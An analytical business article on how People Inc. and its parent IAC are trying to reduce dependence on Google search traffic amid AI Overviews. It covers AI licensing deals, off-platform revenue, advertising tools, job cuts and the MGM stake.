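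Google sometimes places Top Stories, its row of recent news articles, inside an AI Overview. Shehata, of the search-data firm NewzDash, expects news sites that opt out to lose their place in that row. NewzDash found that the row did not appear elsewhere on the same page, so those sites could disappear from Top Stories on that page. But the firm hasn't published its sample sizes, and Google hasn't confirmed Shehata's reading, according to Search Engine Journal's *What opting out of Google’s AI search features means now*. *People* has more to lose than Allrecipes, because celebrity news is much more likely than a recipe to appear in Top Stories.

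Publishers also lacked the figures they needed to decide whether to opt out. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) explains that the reports, launched in June, count impressions, meaning how often a site appears in AI features. They did not show how many people clicked. "Everyone is holding off," said Chris Dicker, whose company Candr Media owns the review site Trusted Reviews, in Abu-Fadel's *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (2026).

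The CMA gave Google until 3 December to supply click figures to publishers in Britain. Digiday reports that publishers have begun to assess Google's new click data. In November, however, Google had not confirmed that publishers outside Britain would get the same information.

The CMA also requires Google to label visits that come from its AI features. Publishers can then test Reid's claim about "quality clicks" by checking whether those readers stay longer or view more pages than other visitors from search.

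None of this requires Google to pay publishers. The CMA expects the opt-out to strengthen publishers' negotiating position and has said it will consider further measures on fair value if needed. The opt-out lets People Inc. withhold its articles, but that helps in a negotiation only if Google values having them. Abu-Fadel reports that David Buttle, founder of the publishers' AI standards coalition SPUR, thinks Google wants to send just enough traffic to keep publishers in its AI features without paying them. If he is right, better links in AI Overviews could weaken the case for payment even as they help publishers' traffic.

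### Two lawsuits about different businesses

People Inc. sued Google in August 2025 over advertising technology, not AI Overviews. The April 2025 ruling against Google's advertising business is therefore relevant to the case, but a win would not decide whether Google may use People Inc.'s articles in AI answers.

The argument about traffic has nonetheless come up in the American government's case against Google's advertising business. Arguing against a break-up, Google told the court in 2025 that "the open web is already in rapid decline". A few months earlier Nick Fox, a senior Google executive, had said that "the web is thriving". Lichtenberg reports that Google later explained that the court filing referred to display advertising on the open web. That explanation fits the subject of the case, so the filing is weak evidence that Google privately accepts publishers' account of their lost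 visits.

Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, made a complaint closer to Vogel's when it sued Google over AI Overviews in September 2025. It argued that Google uses its power in search to make publishers supply material for AI answers. Google calls the claims meritless and says AI Overviews make search more useful and send visits to a wider range of sites. The new control may help Google argue that publishers now have a choice, but Google had been running AI Overviews for more than two years before it offered the control worldwide.

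## How IAC has tried to rely less on Google

Besides claiming to have foreseen the end of search traffic, Diller wrote in IAC's shareholder letter of 28 April 2026 that the company now had its own sources of readers. A week later, AdExchanger reports, he told investors that IAC built its traffic "with our own hands, not dependent on anyone else". This is too strong, because although People Inc. earns a growing share of its money without Google's help, much of that money comes from other technology companies. Visits to its own websites also brought in more than half of its digital revenue as late as mid-2026.

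### Payments from AI companies

People Inc. licenses its articles to AI companies in two ways. OpenAI pays a lump sum to use as much of the material as it likes, which Vogel calls "all you can eat". Microsoft's deal is "a la carte", through a marketplace it set up where AI companies pay publishers each time they use their content. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, is the first buyer.

Vogel traces the OpenAI deal to "a very fateful meeting" with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman around the time ChatGPT went on sale. AdExchanger reports that the meeting convinced People Inc. that AI answers would replace search, and that Vogel concluded "we need to have leverage". After the OpenAI and Microsoft deals, the company added a content partnership with Meta at the end of 2025.

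Vogel says he is happy with either model, as long as AI companies respect the content and pay for it. A lump sum provides steady income until the contract ends, even if OpenAI hardly uses the articles. Pay-per-use income can grow with Copilot, but it can also shrink if Microsoft changes how often Copilot draws on publishers. Vogel would not tell analysts what the Microsoft deal was worth or how long it would last, according to the *Earnings call transcript* (2025) for IAC's third quarter.

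People Inc.'s "licensing and other" revenue grew 26% in the first quarter of 2026. AdExchanger reports that the company credited its Meta partnership, Apple News+ and its own advertising tool, D/Cipher+. Since growth in this category can come partly from Apple or advertising, the figure is only a rough guide to what AI companies pay.

### Readers on other companies' apps

People Inc. also publishes on services it doesn't own. One is Apple News+, a paid news and magazine subscription whose proceeds Apple shares with publishers. On Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, People Inc. mostly earns money by selling brands a place in its posts and videos. Its fashion title *InStyle*, for example, makes a mock reality show called *The Intern* in episodes of three or four minutes, which Vogel says get millions of views each.

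The company bought Feedfeed, a network of food influencers, in 2025 to sell more social advertising. Vogel told investors that the price was undisclosed and "not material", and Diller then said it was around $10 million.

Views on these outside, or "off-platform", services rose from 9.5 billion in the second quarter of 2023 to 14.7 billion in the second quarter of 2025. The off-platform audience grew 66% year over year in the third quarter of 2025 and 27% in the first quarter of 2026.

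But each view earns very little. AdExchanger's figures for the second quarter of 2025, as People Inc. reported them at the time, show $260.4 million of digital revenue, of which $93 million came from off-platform sources and the other $167 million from the company's own sites.

- **Off-platform:** $93 million divided by 14.7 billion views is about 0.6 cents a view.
- **Own sites:** $167 million divided by 2.2 billion core sessions is about 7.6 cents a session.

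One visit was therefore worth about as much as 12 views elsewhere. At those rates, People Inc. would need about 1.2 billion extra views to make up for losing 100 million visits.

A visit can include several pages of advertising, while a view may be a few seconds of video, so the two units differ. The $93 million probably also includes money barely related to views, such as OpenAI's lump sum, so a typical view may bring in even less than 0.6 cents. But core sessions cover only the main sites, while the $167 million appears to cover all of them, which makes a visit look slightly more valuable than it is. The calculation also leaves out the value of Instagram views that later lead people to visit Allrecipes.

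Halpin told analysts to assume that about 30% of any additional off-platform revenue would become adjusted EBITDA, and said that the margin on the company's own sites was higher.

### D/Cipher and advertising on other sites

D/Cipher works without cookies because it chooses where to place an advertisement based on the subject of the page. It uses what People Inc. has learned from its own readers about which subjects go with which purchases. For example, if people reading about kitchen renovations often go on to compare loans, a bank might want to advertise beside the renovation articles.

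D/Cipher+ applies the same data to other publishers' pages, so People Inc. can make money from readers who never visit its sites. Vogel told investors in November 2025 that this made the market for the company's advertising products four or five times as large, and that the company could also use the tool for advertising on internet-connected televisions.

It was still a small business in August 2025, when Vogel expected it to become a "material contributor" the following year. By May 2026, the company was citing it as one of the main reasons its licensing and other revenue had grown.

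D/Cipher+ is still partly exposed to the loss of search traffic, though. Its data come from visits to People Inc.'s sites, and those visits are falling, although they still number more than 1.5 billion a quarter. It also depends on other publishers having readers, and many of those publishers are losing search traffic too.

### Events and products of its own

Live events earn money from sponsors and can supply material for social media. Vogel also wants more of what he calls editorial "tent poles", regular features, such as *Food & Wine*'s Best New Chefs, that the company can sell in several forms. The company has launched a *People* app and the recipe service MyRecipes, which connect it directly to readers.

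Magazine subscriptions are unlikely to fill the gap. People Inc. ships about 250 million magazines a year, and Diller says it does so profitably, but its print revenue fell 16% to $127.6 million in the third quarter of 2026, as Rijo reports.

Diller is more excited about what he calls "inversion". A publisher normally licenses a magazine's name to a manufacturer for a fee, but Diller wants People Inc. to own the product, as "the principal, rather than the licensor". On the November 2025 call, he asked why *Travel + Leisure* hadn't produced the hotel drama *The White Lotus*, and why Investopedia hadn't invented *Shark Tank*, the television show where entrepreneurs pitch to investors. He also pointed out that the company tests 16,000 products a year, and said there had to be something valuable in that.

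These examples are all successes that Diller picked in hindsight. The products that People Inc. has described are more modest. *Southern Living* is launching a sweet tea and sells plans for Southern-style houses, and People Inc. has introduced a product-review service called WeReview. Diller counted 19 such initiatives in his April 2026 letter. He had warned in November, when the idea was only a month or two old, that the real inventions would "take a while".

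Owning products fits Diller's aim of independence better than licensing does. It's also riskier, because the owner has to pay for every bottle of tea that doesn't sell, whereas a licensor can collect its fee without paying for production.

### New reporting and job cuts

In May 2026 Halpin explained People Inc.'s move from evergreen articles to new reporting. He said AI tools can easily replicate evergreen articles, but new reporting can attract readers before those tools copy it. Vogel argued that AI companies had already crawled the existing sources of information, so "what's really valuable is people who are making new information".

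This strategy makes sense for *People*, whose celebrity news is worth most on the day it appears. It's harder to apply to Allrecipes, where a good roast chicken recipe is useful for years. New reporting also costs more to sustain, because news soon stops earning money, while an old recipe can keep earning without further work. The strategy could still pay off if new articles bring in licensing fees as well as readers, and several AI companies now pay for content.

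The company has paid for part of the change by cutting jobs. In late 2025 it laid off about 6% of its staff, which Halpin expected to save $60 million a year. He said about half of the savings would go to profit and the rest to digital projects such as D/Cipher+ and the *People* app.

On 29 October 2026, People Inc. cut another 195 jobs, again about 6% of its workforce. *People Inc. Cuts 195 Staffers Across Print and Legacy Web Brands* (Knapp, 2026) quotes Vogel's memo to staff, which said that the "vast majority" of those affected worked in print and "legacy web businesses". Vogel added that the company had hired 320 people so far that year. The hiring supports his claim that he is moving money into new work, but a second round of cuts within about a year suggests that the older businesses are shrinking too fast for one round to be enough.

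### Testing the claim of independence

People Inc. restated its earlier results in 2026, so older figures don't match newer ones. For example, it first reported digital revenue of $269 million for the third quarter of 2025, then restated it as $283.2 million. Part of the difference may come from M&I, an old print advertising agency that People Inc. moved into the D/Cipher team and shifted towards digital media. A fair test of Diller's claim would use only the restated figures.

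IAC had made progress by the middle of 2026. Digiday reports that non-session revenue, which doesn't depend on visits to the company's sites, rose 16% from a year earlier to $125 million in the second quarter. Its share of digital revenue rose from 39% to 43%. Revenue that depends on visits was flat.

Google's direct contribution to digital revenue has shrunk too. Its visitors brought in an estimated $35 million in the second quarter of 2026, about 12% of digital revenue, compared with about 17% a year earlier by the same method (28% of visits × 61% of revenue). Some of that drop came from Google sending fewer visitors. But total digital revenue grew over the same year, so other income more than covered the loss.

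The third quarter was weaker. Digital revenue grew 2% to $288.5 million, but only because licensing revenue rose 49%, or about $17 million, to $52.7 million. Digital advertising fell 8%, and digital revenue excluding licensing fell about $12 million, or 5%. Digital adjusted EBITDA fell 2% to $72 million. According to 久遠, non-session revenue was again 43% of the digital total, so its share had stopped rising, at least for one quarter.

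Growth slowed from 14% in the last quarter of 2025 to 8% in the first quarter of 2026. Quartr's *People Incorporated (PPLI) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) reports 6% growth for the second quarter.

Diller's colleagues describe the company's position more carefully than he does. In August 2026 Vogel told investors that "we're not out the other side of it", and that they could see the effect of falling sessions in the company's numbers. He had decided to keep allowing Google's crawler partly for that reason. IAC also listed "our reliance on search engines and third-party platforms" among its risks in the cautionary statement at the end of Diller's April letter, and mentioned Google by name. Companies write such lists broadly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence that IAC expected trouble. Still, it fits poorly with Diller's claim, a few pages earlier, that the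 company had successfully moved away from depending on search engines.

When an analyst asked in November 2025 how People Inc. was keeping up its visits, Vogel named email, direct traffic, referrals from other sites and Google Discover. Visits from Discover may reduce People Inc.'s reliance on search, but they still depend on Google.

### Apple and the AI companies as new dependencies

Vogel argues that the other platforms are safer partners because they and People Inc. want the same thing. Google had to send readers away to publishers' sites, so in his view it lost something with every click. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube keep their users, and People Inc.'s videos give those users a reason to stay.

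He's right that this removes one source of conflict. But People Inc. still doesn't control how many people see its videos, because each platform decides what to recommend. It also gives up visits to its own site, where it has earned the most per reader. If TikTok starts favouring other videos, People Inc. will have little more say over that than it had over Google's rankings.

Licensing gives the company a contract that requires the other side to pay, which it never had from Google search. That protection lasts only as long as the contract, and IAC learned from Ask.com what can happen when a large technology company won't renew on the old terms. Licensing made up about 18% of digital revenue in the third quarter of 2026, probably more than visitors from Google did. AI companies are also awkward customers for a publisher, because a good answer in ChatGPT or Copilot can replace a visit to its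 site just as an AI Overview can.

People Inc. is nonetheless better off with several partners than with one. Losing Microsoft or Meta would hurt it less than losing Google would have in 2021, when most of its visits came from search. The company has sensibly spread its dependence across more companies, though Diller described something different to investors.

### MGM as a hedge

Diller also sees IAC's stake in the casino company MGM Resorts as protection against AI. IAC bought 12% of MGM for about $1 billion in August 2020, Digiday reports, and its stake has since more than doubled. In his April 2026 letter, Diller called the combination of publishing and casinos "a perfect hedge" because he expects AI to disrupt media but not trips to Las Vegas.

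MGM isn't clearly a hedge, which normally means an investment that tends to gain when another one loses. Diller told analysts in November 2025 that he "wouldn't call it a hedge against the other". He was answering Jason Helfstein of the investment bank Oppenheimer, who said that IAC's shares already moved with MGM's and asked why anyone would buy MGM through IAC. Diller replied that buyers also got his publishing ambitions. Halpin added that IAC's share price was low enough to make this a cheaper way to own MGM.

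The MGM stake has made the parent company's results much more volatile. People Incorporated reported an unrealised gain of $721.7 million on MGM in the second quarter of 2026, followed by an unrealised loss of $1.12 billion in the third. That loss was almost four times People Inc.'s digital revenue for the quarter, and it came as visits to the publisher's sites were falling at their fastest rate yet. Diller could still be right about AI and casinos in the long run, because MGM's share price also depends on spending in Las Vegas. But the stake at best protects shareholders, and it doesn't bring readers to sites such as Allrecipes.
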